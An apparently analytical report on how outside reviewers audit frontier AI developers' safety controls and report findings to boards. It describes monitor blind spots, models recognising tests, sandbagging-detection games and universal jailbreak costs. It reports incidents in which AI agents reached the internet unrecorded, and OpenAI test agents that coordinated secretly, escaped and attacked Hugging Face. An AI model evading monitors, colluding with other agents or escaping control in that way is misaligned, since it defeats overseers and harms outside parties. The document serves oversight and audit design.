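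A reviewer can test only what the company provides or publishes. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, graded five developers using only public documents. It looked at six practices, including monitoring, outside review and plans for containing a model that tries to evade human control. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*.

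The companies ranked differently on containment plans alone. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) reports that OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, partly because it had repeatedly stopped work after security incidents. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest on publishing such a plan, although Anthropic had tied for the best grade overall.

OpenAI replied that it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline, and that it has used this process. Google said the report didn't reflect all its safety measures, but didn't say whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risks. Inc. Russia, which reported the Google and Meta replies, quotes a lawyer who explains the silence by saying that customers may sue for false advertising if a company publishes a very specific promise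 and then breaks it.

The replies don't refute the grades, because Guidelight never claimed that a company without a published plan had no plan. An F for Meta means outsiders can't confirm much about its controls. A C+ has a similar limit, since a well-written policy doesn't prove that staff follow it. A board can settle these questions by asking management for the unpublished plan and a record of its last rehearsal.

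Reviewers who test only public products can also miss what happens inside the company. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who wrote a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, say companies often have not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. If so, a reviewer could accurately report that a public chatbot's safeguards work while employees and AI agents use the same model without them.

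### Results that expire

AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, and expected it to resist every model released in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12, at a median cost of $168 per run, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A defence can become outdated even if nobody changes it, because attackers improve. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

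A model can change without getting a new name. About a month after AISI first tested Mythos Preview, it tested a newer version of the same model. In 3 of 10 attempts, this version solved a simulated network that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi), METR evaluated an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A report to the board should therefore identify the exact version the reviewer tested, not just the model's name.

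The risk from small changes also adds up. Suppose a company updates its monitor or the software around it 50 times a year, and each update has a 2 percent chance of breaking something important. The chance that no update does so during the year is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. An annual review that was correct when the reviewer signed it could therefore be wrong for most of the year.

Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding remains valid, and that a finding expire automatically when a key condition no longer holds. For a monitor, the conditions might be that the company still uses the same version, on the same servers, to watch the same model. This only works if someone checks the conditions, and the reviewer may have left by the time one changes.

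### Why expert testing gives no overall rate

One objection is that good reviewers don't test at random, but look first where they know controls tend to fail. FAR.AI's results strongly support this. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. On xAI's Grok 4.5, the random attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones found 385. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the totals were 18 and 231, respectively.

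A reviewer who wants to find weaknesses should use experts. But neither the expert attacks nor the random ones give a failure rate that a board could apply to the rest of the model's use. The experts chose attacks they expected to work, so their success rate depends as much on their skill as on the safeguard. The random attacks give a rate only for random combinations of the techniques in FAR.AI's collection, and real attackers don't choose techniques at random.

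The cost of finding a failure is often more useful than a failure rate. FAR.AI estimated that finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on two other models after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200. A director can compare these figures with the resources of a likely attacker. The figures for Grok and Gemini are only upper limits, because someone with a better idea could spend less, and a jailbreak costs almost nothing to reuse.

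Expert testing is best used to find a monitor's blind spots, and random sampling to measure how often they occur in ordinary use. A reviewer could have experts attack the monitor, then check a random sample of last month's sessions for the blind spots they found. This gives a usable rate for those blind spots, but not for any that the experts missed.

### Remedies

**Repeated tests** are best at catching changes, because a reviewer can rerun a fixed set after each update and learn within hours whether something that used to work has broken. But a set that never changes will keep missing the same things, and a developer that has seen the questions may train its model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in August 2026 in which an outside evaluator tested a Google system without revealing its test prompts to Google. Keeping prompts secret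 prevents the developer from training the model on them, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested.

**Deeper access** helps with test awareness and with the parts of the company that outsiders can't see. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings so they can look for signs that it recognises a test even when it doesn't write this down. They could also try "steering", which means altering the model's internal activity. For example, they could weaken its recognition that it is being tested and check whether its behaviour gets worse. These tools are imperfect, so a model that still behaves well after steering may still recognise the test in a form that the tool doesn't reach.

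Access can also help in a less technical way, because a company may notice gaps in its own list while preparing records for an outside reader. Anthropic found the missing transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, while gathering records to share with METR. A reviewer can't rely on this, because a company may also overlook records that nobody asks for.

**Planted faults** test the reviewers. Someone outside the review team puts known flaws into a copy of the control and counts how many the reviewers find. If they find 15 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is 75 percent. If they also find 30 real flaws, and real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 40 real flaws in total, and about 10 remain undiscovered.

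As with capture-recapture, the estimate is too low if the real flaws are harder to find than the planted ones. If the 30 real flaws that reviewers found are only a quarter of the total, there are 120 and 90 remain undiscovered. People can plant only flaws they have thought of, and these are probably easier to find than flaws nobody has imagined. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one, since a team that misses half the planted flaws has no basis for reassuring the board.

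UK AISI has used a version of this check on its own monitor for cheating, testing it against examples that staff had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. Even so, UK AISI presents the monitor's results as lower bounds. It says it also published an "auditing game" in December 2025 that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team typically prepares models with a hidden behaviour and another tries to identify those models, so the organisers know the right answers.

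**Continuous checks** cover real use, so no one has to simulate it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's most worrying observations of the model came only from monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review that preceded wider internal use. The paper argues that companies should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring, and less on tests before deployment. But a company may detect a harmful action only after the model has taken it.

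Continuous checks also depend on monitors, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. When a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the written reasoning has less evidence to use.

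Anthropic's wider search for incidents scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But Claude may share the blind spots of the Claude models whose work it was reviewing, and the other 472 million transcripts received only the first scan. If a reviewer read 3,000 of those at random and found no incidents, that would rule out a rate above one in 1,000, but the search could still have missed as many as 472,000 cases.

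## What should a report to the board say?

A board report could truthfully state that Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found no new incidents as serious as the known ones, without mentioning that most of the transcripts received only a first scan. A reviewer therefore has to consider both whether a sentence is true and what directors will conclude from it. Government and internal auditors have rules for this that AI reviewers can use.

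### The parts of a finding

GAO publishes the Yellow Book, the standards for auditing US government programmes. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to audits of a programme's performance that began on or after 15 December 2025. For these audits, GAO's *Requirements* divides a finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect. The criteria are what should be happening, and the condition is what the auditor found. The cause explains the gap between them, and the effect is what the gap has led to or could lead to.

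In the invented monitoring case, the criterion is the company's claim that it records every agent session. The condition is that 5 of 60 recordings are missing. If the cause is that nobody connected a group of old servers to the monitor, the potential effect is that an agent could misbehave on those servers without being recorded.

Management can easily dismiss a finding that has no criterion by replying that it never promised to record everything. Naming the wrong cause leads to the wrong repair. GAO suggests that auditors consider whether the evidence convincingly supports the cause they name. Here, the reviewer could look up other sessions on the old servers. If the monitor recorded half of them, a missing connection can't be the full explanation.

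Auditors don't always need all four parts. An evaluator the company hired only to measure how often a control fails may report the condition alone, but the board then won't know what to repair.

Internal auditors also grade each finding. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services* bases the grade on how likely the harm is and how large it could be. It recommends defining grades such as "high" and "low" in advance, so that different auditors would grade similar findings the same way. In its example, to save time, staff often skip matching invoices to orders and deliveries. The auditors grade this "high" because it could lead to large losses, although the example mentions no actual loss.

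The recommendation comes next. GAO's *Report Content* requires it to address the cause, and advises auditors to make it specific, measurable and addressed to someone with the authority to act. "The head of security should connect the old servers to the monitor by 31 January" meets all of these criteria, while "Improve monitoring" meets none. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes a due date in its sample finding, and proposes that auditors ask for evidence of the repair before closing a finding.

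The last part of the report is management's response. The IIA wants internal auditors to try to agree on the grade with management before they issue the report. This is riskier for an outside reviewer, because a company paying for the review can push for a milder grade. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions at set points. The auditor would document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. An open disagreement about a grade gives the board information that a private compromise would hide.

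### Writing for directors

A director needs to know why the control matters, what could happen if it fails, and what the board has to decide. A director can do without the server names, the software version, and the steps that reproduce the failure, which an engineer needs to repair the monitor.

For example, an engineer might read that "the session recorder does not start on hosts running the old system image". A director might read that "AI agents can work on some of our servers without leaving a recording, and from those servers they can reach the model's weights". The director's version leaves out how the recorder fails and adds the access to the weights, which the engineer already knows about.

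GAO recommends plain, nontechnical language and warns that unnecessary detail "may even conceal the real message". It also requires auditors, where appropriate, to relate the failures they found to the number of cases they examined. "Five missing recordings" sounds trivial unless the report adds that this was 5 of 60, or about 1,000 a week. A report is better without adjectives such as "alarming", which invite an argument about tone.

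Many reports open with an overall rating. The scale in the IIA's guide runs from "satisfactory" through "needs improvement" to "unsatisfactory", and the guide notes that one serious finding may outweigh several minor ones. If nine of a company's controls work but the tenth lets any employee access the model weights, a score of nine out of ten would mislead the board.

### How sure is the reviewer?

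The reviewer should state the confidence in each claim separately, because a finding usually contains several claims and the reviewer may be much surer of some than of others. In the monitoring case, the reviewer knows that five recordings are missing. The number of unrecorded sessions is less certain, between 330 and 2,200 a week. The cause is probably the old servers, and nobody knows the chance of a theft. Labelling the whole finding "high confidence" would be wrong for at least two of these claims.

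Auditors have standard terms for how sure they are of their overall conclusion. The main international standard for checking claims other than past financial accounts is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It allows two levels of assurance:

- **Reasonable assurance** means that the auditor has done enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The conclusion is a positive statement, such as "the monitor recorded agents' sessions as the company claims, in all material respects".
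- **Limited assurance** involves less work and a higher risk of error. The conclusion is that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

A director could easily miss the difference between a reasonable-assurance conclusion and a limited-assurance one. The IAASB therefore requires a limited-assurance report to state that its level of assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. A reviewer can use both levels in one report, such as reasonable assurance on the protection of the weights and limited assurance on the monitor.

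GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* also describes "agreed-upon procedures", in which an auditor carries out specified tests and reports the results without giving an opinion. Many evaluations of AI models are similar, in that an evaluator tries, say, 300 attacks, reports how many worked, and leaves the reader to interpret the result. Under GAO's rules, the people who agreed to the tests are responsible for whether those tests were sufficient. If management chose the 300 attacks, the directors should know that no outsider has judged whether they were the right ones.

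### Clean, qualified, adverse and withheld conclusions

If the auditor has enough evidence and finds nothing materially wrong, the conclusion is clean, which the standard calls "unmodified". Otherwise, the conclusion depends on what went wrong and how much of the company's claim it affects.

| Problem | Affects part of the claim | Affects the claim as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim is materially wrong | Qualified | Adverse |
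| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified | Withheld |

A qualified conclusion uses the words "except for". The reviewer might write that the monitor recorded agents' sessions as claimed, except for those on one group of old servers. An adverse conclusion would be that the company's claim to record agents' sessions is wrong. If the company refused to provide any list of sessions, the reviewer would have to resign or issue a "disclaimer", which is a statement that the reviewer cannot reach a conclusion.

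The conclusion in the monitoring case could be qualified or adverse. The flaw affects only about 8 percent of sessions, which favours a qualified conclusion. But if an agent can choose which server it runs on, it can avoid the monitor whenever it wants, and an adverse conclusion is more accurate. US financial auditors must give an adverse opinion on a company's controls if they find even one material weakness. A report on AI controls should therefore state which rule the reviewer followed, or directors may think that "qualified" means the weakness is minor.

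Companies could try to hide a bad result by refusing access to the evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-point scale on which the lowest rating is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". If lack of access prevents the evaluator from rating even one item, the whole system gets this rating. This removes the incentive to refuse access, but a reader who looks only at the overall rating can't tell whether the evaluator also found something wrong elsewhere. The IAASB avoids this problem by requiring auditors who lack evidence on one matter but know of a material error in another to describe both.

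### AI Assurance Levels

The terms "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance" don't specify what a reviewer of an AI company should have seen. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could satisfy the White House Accord with assessments of vastly different rigour. Her firm sells AI assessments and might benefit from stricter standards, but the Accord does leave the level of rigour open.

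Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. Each level includes the access from the levels below it.

| Level | Time | Access | Evidence | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, and statements by the company | Differences between written policy and practice; undisclosed systems |
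| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Repeats of some company tests; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related messages; authority to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring; detailed records of how the company uses its computers | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
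| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Checks of the hardware; several audit teams working independently | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately. AAL-2 was expected to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

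The main obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 are technical and institutional rather than financial. To confirm that a company has no secret models, an auditor has to account for nearly all of its computing power, which is technically difficult. The auditor also needs to examine the most valuable files in the industry without creating a new way to steal them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software for this kind of protected testing, but only on small systems that were not in real use. AAL-3 also depends on institutions the paper proposes, including a system for accrediting auditors and a body to oversee them, and someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. The paper said AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

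The level indicates how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Directors should also know that an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If directors suspect that managers are hiding something, neither level of audit is designed to detect it.

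### The statement of limits

Every report needs a short statement of what the reviewer did not or could not establish. For the monitoring case, it might read:

> We tested 60 of about 12,000 agent sessions from the first week of November. We picked the 60 at random from the servers' own records. Our results apply to that week and to the version of the monitor then in use. We did not test how staff respond to alerts or what agents do in web browsers. Management refused to let us interview the contractors who maintain the old servers. We have left the servers' names out of this copy for security reasons. The monitor may have weaknesses that we did not find.

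Most of this follows GAO's rules. Auditors must explain how the items they tested relate to the whole population and whether the results apply to the rest of it. If readers could assume an audit covered more than it did, the auditors must state what they left out. They must also report any significant refusal or excessive delay in giving them access to records or people, and describe the nature of any sensitive information they omitted.

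If a company refused access, this statement may need more than a sentence about it. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses without a good reason, auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against it, which is called drawing an adverse inference. GAO lets auditors consider reporting a gap in the evidence as a finding in its own right. For instance, if a company can't produce last month's logs, their absence may be a weakness regardless of what they would have shown.

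A report's date matters because the control may change soon after the test. The IAASB doesn't let auditors date a report earlier than the day they obtained the evidence for it. Reviewers of AI safety controls should also give the period they tested and the versions of the model and the monitor.

Without these details, a reviewer could write "No significant weaknesses were found" after six months of attacks on the monitor or after an afternoon spent reading the company's policies. The sentence also doesn't define "significant". US financial auditing rules ban "no significant deficiencies" letters to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

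Suppose a reviewer of a different monitor checks 300 sessions and finds that it recorded them all. The reviewer could accurately write, "The monitor recorded all 300 sessions that we picked at random from November, so it probably missed fewer than 1 percent of that month's sessions, but we did not test whether it detects forbidden actions." This is longer, but a director who reads it knows to ask for a test of detection next.

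### The monitoring case as a finding

This version of the case assumes that the five missing sessions all ran on the old servers, and that no second system covers them.

| Part | Text of the finding |
| --- | --- |
| Expected | The company's risk report states that a monitor records every session in which an AI agent works on internal systems. |
| Found | The monitor missed 5 of 60 randomly selected sessions in the first week of November. This suggests that it misses about 1,000 of 12,000 a week, though the figure could be anywhere from 330 to 2,200. |
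| Cause | All five sessions ran on old servers that nobody had connected to the monitor. |
| Possible effect | An agent on these servers could copy the model's weights without leaving a recording. We do not know whether this has happened. |
| Grade | Material weakness, because no other control covers these sessions. |
| Recommendation | The head of security should block agents from these servers today, and restore access only after an outside test of the repaired monitor. |
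| Management's answer | Management accepts the facts and will block access today. It considers this a significant deficiency because it knows of no theft. |

Management's argument about the grade is weak because the missing recordings are the evidence that would have revealed a theft, and a weakness can be material before anyone has exploited it. The directors can see this because the finding includes both the reason for the grade and management's objection.

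Once the reviewer knows that the old servers are the cause, the servers' records should show exactly how many sessions ran on them, and that count could replace the wide range in the finding. GAO also suggests that an experienced auditor who did not work on the audit check every figure against the evidence before the report goes out.

### The objection to long caveats

A long list of limits can protect the reviewer more than it helps the board. If the monitor fails a month after a clean report, the reviewer can point to the sentence saying that some weaknesses may not have been found, which would have been true however careless the testing was. Standard wording makes this worse. IAASB requires at least 15 elements in an assurance report, including statements about the auditor's ethics rules and quality control. Directors will probably stop reading pages that are almost the same every year.

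But a board can't use a result without knowing what it covers. Directors who believe that a reviewer tested all of the company's agents may approve wider use of agents that nobody has tested. Desai similarly warns that customers may mistake a favorable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Stating the limits of a review can also make the reviewer more accountable. GAO explains that describing them shows readers how much responsibility the auditors are taking for the information. For example, a reviewer who excludes only web browsers has accepted responsibility for the rest of the monitor.

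The objection is strongest against caveats that would fit any report. A board can't act on "all testing has inherent limitations", but if it reads "we did not test web browsers", it could order the missing test. The warning about undiscovered weaknesses is also general, but it is worth keeping because readers easily forget it and it takes only one sentence.

Auditing rules also limit what a reviewer can leave to the caveats. Under IAASB's standard, an auditor who lacks evidence on something that could be material has to qualify the conclusion, withhold it or resign, even if the report discloses the gap elsewhere. GAO requires auditors to describe important weaknesses in the evidence next to the findings they affect, as well as in the section on methods. A reviewer of an AI developer's controls could do the same and move standard caveats to an appendix. If the caveats specific to the review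 still run to several pages, the reviewer probably doesn't have enough evidence for a conclusion and should withhold it.

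## Who should be told, how soon, and what if nothing is done?

A reviewer who learns that AI agents can reach a company's model weights without being recorded should normally tell management first. An engineer may know something the reviewer doesn't, for example that another team keeps copies of the missing recordings. Managers are also the only people who can block the agents the same day.

The managers who can repair a control often chose it, and they may have a launch date to meet. They can hold back a finding without meaning to hide it, because they expect to finish the repair before anyone needs to know. The reviewer can prevent this by sending the chair of the board committee a short notice of the finding on the day managers receive the draft, and stating in it that management has not yet checked the facts. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the reviewer can withdraw it in writing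 so that the directors see what changed and why. When a finding casts doubt on the managers' honesty, the reviewer should report it only to the directors, as British auditors may.

### Private meetings with directors

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised that a board committee would receive outside reviewers' reports, but not that the reports would bypass executives. The reviewer's contract should settle this by letting the reviewer write to the committee and meet it without management's permission, and by requiring the committee's consent before management can end the review early.

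Financial auditors also meet directors with no executives in the room. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of its listed companies to meet periodically, and separately, with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. These meetings work best on a fixed schedule. If a reviewer has to request one, the chief executive will infer that something is wrong, and a reviewer who hopes to be hired again may not ask. At a scheduled meeting, a director can ask which tests the reviewer wanted to run and couldn't, or which sentences management wanted to change.

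The drawback is that directors hear criticism of people who aren't there to correct it. The committee can put the criticism to management afterwards and record the answer.

### Internal audit

Outside reviewers usually leave after a few weeks or months, so someone inside the company has to keep track of what they found. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes giving this kind of work to internal auditors under a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board. The chief audit executive drafts an annual audit plan, which the board or one of its committees approves. This gives directors a chance to notice if managers try to keep a troublesome control out of the plan.

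The paper distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decisions. An audit of the model might check whether tests of its hacking skills reflect what it can do. This kind of audit requires scarce experts, and its results go out of date quickly. An audit of the surrounding systems might check whether logs are complete and whether anyone acts on alerts. An audit of decisions looks at who approved a release and what they knew. This is the cheapest kind and its results stay valid longest, but a company can have tidy decision records while its technical controls are failing.

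Employees who do this work know the company well and don't need to share its secrets externally. But outsiders may object that the company is checking its own work, and an engineer who moves into internal audit could end up checking a control they recently built, unless the company imposes a waiting period. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows the systems less well and may want to sell the company other services. The paper favours keeping the chief audit executive in-house and hiring specialists for particular audits. This seems sensible, if only because the person who follows up a repair needs to still be at the company when the repair is due.

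Few developers have promised anything like this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 safety frameworks they examined a score of zero for internal audit. Some of these companies may have internal auditors who check the accounts, or even the safety controls, without the framework mentioning them.

### The committee at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has substantial formal powers. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and can require safeguards or halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. He also testified that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions.

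The committee is less independent than these powers suggest. Chief executive Sam Altman left it in 2024, but Fortune (2025) reported that a year later all its members except Kolter also sat on the company's own board. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026 and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. If it has none, it depends heavily on the company to tell it what to ask about.

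Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject them, and the committee oversees the executives' decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the executives' power to override the advisory group. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear which determinations the directors will see.

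None of this gives an outside reviewer a way to report to the committee. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that outside experts may help the Safety Advisory Group assess a proposed release, but it doesn't describe how those experts could reach the directors. The framework also names a second overseer, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is responsible for oversight under EU rules. A reviewer with a serious finding about a model on sale in Europe would have good reason to write to both the committee and the Irish board.

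OpenAI received a full 61-page report after METR and Redwood Research examined its internal monitoring in summer 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Directors may never see a report that their company receives, so the contract for such a review should name the committee as a recipient.

Employees also need a safe route to the directors, because reviewers learn much of what they know from staff. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published an open letter to its board members, the committee and two advisory bodies. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage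 others from speaking openly. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues can't see the evidence.

### The other four companies

In 2023, Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board. The company described it as five people with no financial stake in Anthropic who would elect a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees can therefore replace directors who ignore a warning, but they don't run the company or approve individual releases. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

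Anthropic's 2025 safety framework required the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer to share their decision with the board and the Trust before deploying a model that might have needed stronger safeguards. They also had to pass on any feedback from outside experts, so the directors received that feedback from the two executives who had made the decision. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only company to document such a risk officer in detail. Anthropic rewrote the framework in 2026. METR has published its reviews of Anthropic's risk report, so directors and trustees can read them directly, though reading a published review does not replace questioning the reviewer in private.

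Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its ultimate overseer is Alphabet's board, which has an audit and compliance committee. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three internal councils that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, but didn't specify which would decide. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. While that authority remains unclear, a reviewer can't rely on a council to stop a release.

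Meta's board has an audit and risk committee, but Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair and controls most of the shareholders' votes. Independent directors can question him and record their objections, but he can replace them. The Future of Life Institute advised Meta to set up a way to audit its safety framework.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, also controls the company. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connected a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about deployment, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. For governance and accountability, the Institute's experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Those grades also cover protection for whistleblowers, so they don't measure the power of a board committee alone.

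The table suggests where a reviewer might address a serious finding if the contract doesn't name a recipient.

| Company | Recipient outside management | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Part-time members with no known staff |
| Anthropic | Independent directors, with a copy to the Trust | The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board |
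| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's audit and compliance committee | AI safety competes with the rest of Alphabet's business |
| Meta | Independent directors on the audit and risk committee | The chief executive controls the votes |
| xAI | Independent directors of SpaceX | The chief executive controls the company, and no published procedure links a warning to a decision |

### How soon?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had been communicating over an improvised message board since 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI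 patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The company disclosed the attack on 21 July.

Ten weeks passed between the first messages and the disclosure, so all of this could have happened between two quarterly meetings. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier signs. Those signs are easier to interpret in hindsight, and a committee that had heard of them in June might have agreed with the staff. But it could at least have asked why the tests were continuing.

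A reviewer should report a weakness immediately if it could allow severe harm before the committee's next meeting, or if someone may already be exploiting it. The reviewer should phone the committee's chair the same day and send a written notice soon after. The reviewer shouldn't wait to find the cause, because directors can order a temporary halt without knowing it.

Other serious findings should arrive before the decision they could change, which often comes before a public release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to the public. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company went further and proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)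 continues. If a reviewer knows that the monitor for such a run is broken, the directors need to know before the run resumes.

Lesser findings can wait for a regular report, but a yearly one is too slow. Major models came out roughly every 110 days, according to figures cited in the internal audit paper in December 2025. At that rate, a finding made the day after a yearly report would wait through three releases. The next table gives the chance that a model is released before the committee hears of a finding. It assumes that releases come exactly 110 days apart and that reviewers are equally likely to find a weakness on any day.

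| Reports to the committee | Average wait | Chance that a release comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 6 months | 85% |
| Quarterly | 6 to 7 weeks | 41% |
| Monthly | 2 weeks | 14% |
| Weekly | 3 to 4 days | 3% |

Even quarterly reports would arrive too late for about two findings in five, so serious findings need their own timetable. But more frequent audits can slow repairs, because the engineers who answer an auditor's questions are often the ones who repair the controls. The internal audit paper suggests keeping yearly audits for parts of the company that change slowly and using automatic checks for the fastest-changing systems. For sudden problems it recommends short reviews. Other organisations complete these in six to eight weeks, so one could fit between two releases.

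### Repairing the weakness and testing the repair

A finding stays open until someone has shown that the repair works. Each finding needs a named owner, because when a task belongs to "the security team", each member can easily leave it to the others. It also needs a deadline, and usually a limit on what the company may do in the meantime. In the monitoring case, the head of security owns the repair, and agents can't use the old servers until the repair has passed a test. This limit also gives the teams that want their servers back a reason to press for the repair.

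The 2017 attack on the credit agency Equifax shows why ordering a repair isn't enough. The company had written procedures for handling security weaknesses, and it told staff to install a security update within 48 hours. They missed one system, and a later scan didn't detect that it was still exposed. Attackers used it to steal the personal data of more than 140 million people.

The person who tests the repair should therefore not be the person who made it. Someone who has spent a month connecting old servers to a monitor will tend to test the servers they remember. The tester should work from an independent list and concentrate on the part that failed. Suppose the repair works for 90 percent of the sessions on the old servers, which account for about one twelfth of all sessions. The monitor now misses only 0.83 percent of sessions overall, so a new random sample of 60 from the whole company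 has about a 61 percent chance of containing no failures:

0.9917^60 ≈ 0.61

If the tester instead takes all 60 sessions from the old servers, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.9^60, or about 0.2 percent. This test would almost certainly have kept open a finding that the first test would probably have closed.

Sometimes management accepts a weakness, for instance because the company is about to retire the system. This can be reasonable, but the company should record who made the decision, on what evidence, and how long the acceptance lasts. If a chief audit executive thinks management has accepted too much risk, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires them to raise it with senior executives and, if those executives don't resolve it, with the board. At an AI developer, each acceptance should also lapse when the company deploys a more capable model, which may make a previously harmless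 weakness dangerous. The committee can then review a list of accepted risks and see which ones management has renewed several times.

### When the board does nothing

Directors may receive a clear warning and fail to act. US law has an answer for auditors of listed companies who come across signs of an illegal act. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out these steps:

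1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the accounts. Possible fines and damages count.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor informs management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
3. The auditor assesses the response. The next duty applies if the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither management nor the board has arranged timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this failure to justify resigning or departing from a standard opinion. The auditor must then report these conclusions directly to the full board.
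4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and to give the auditor a copy of the notice.
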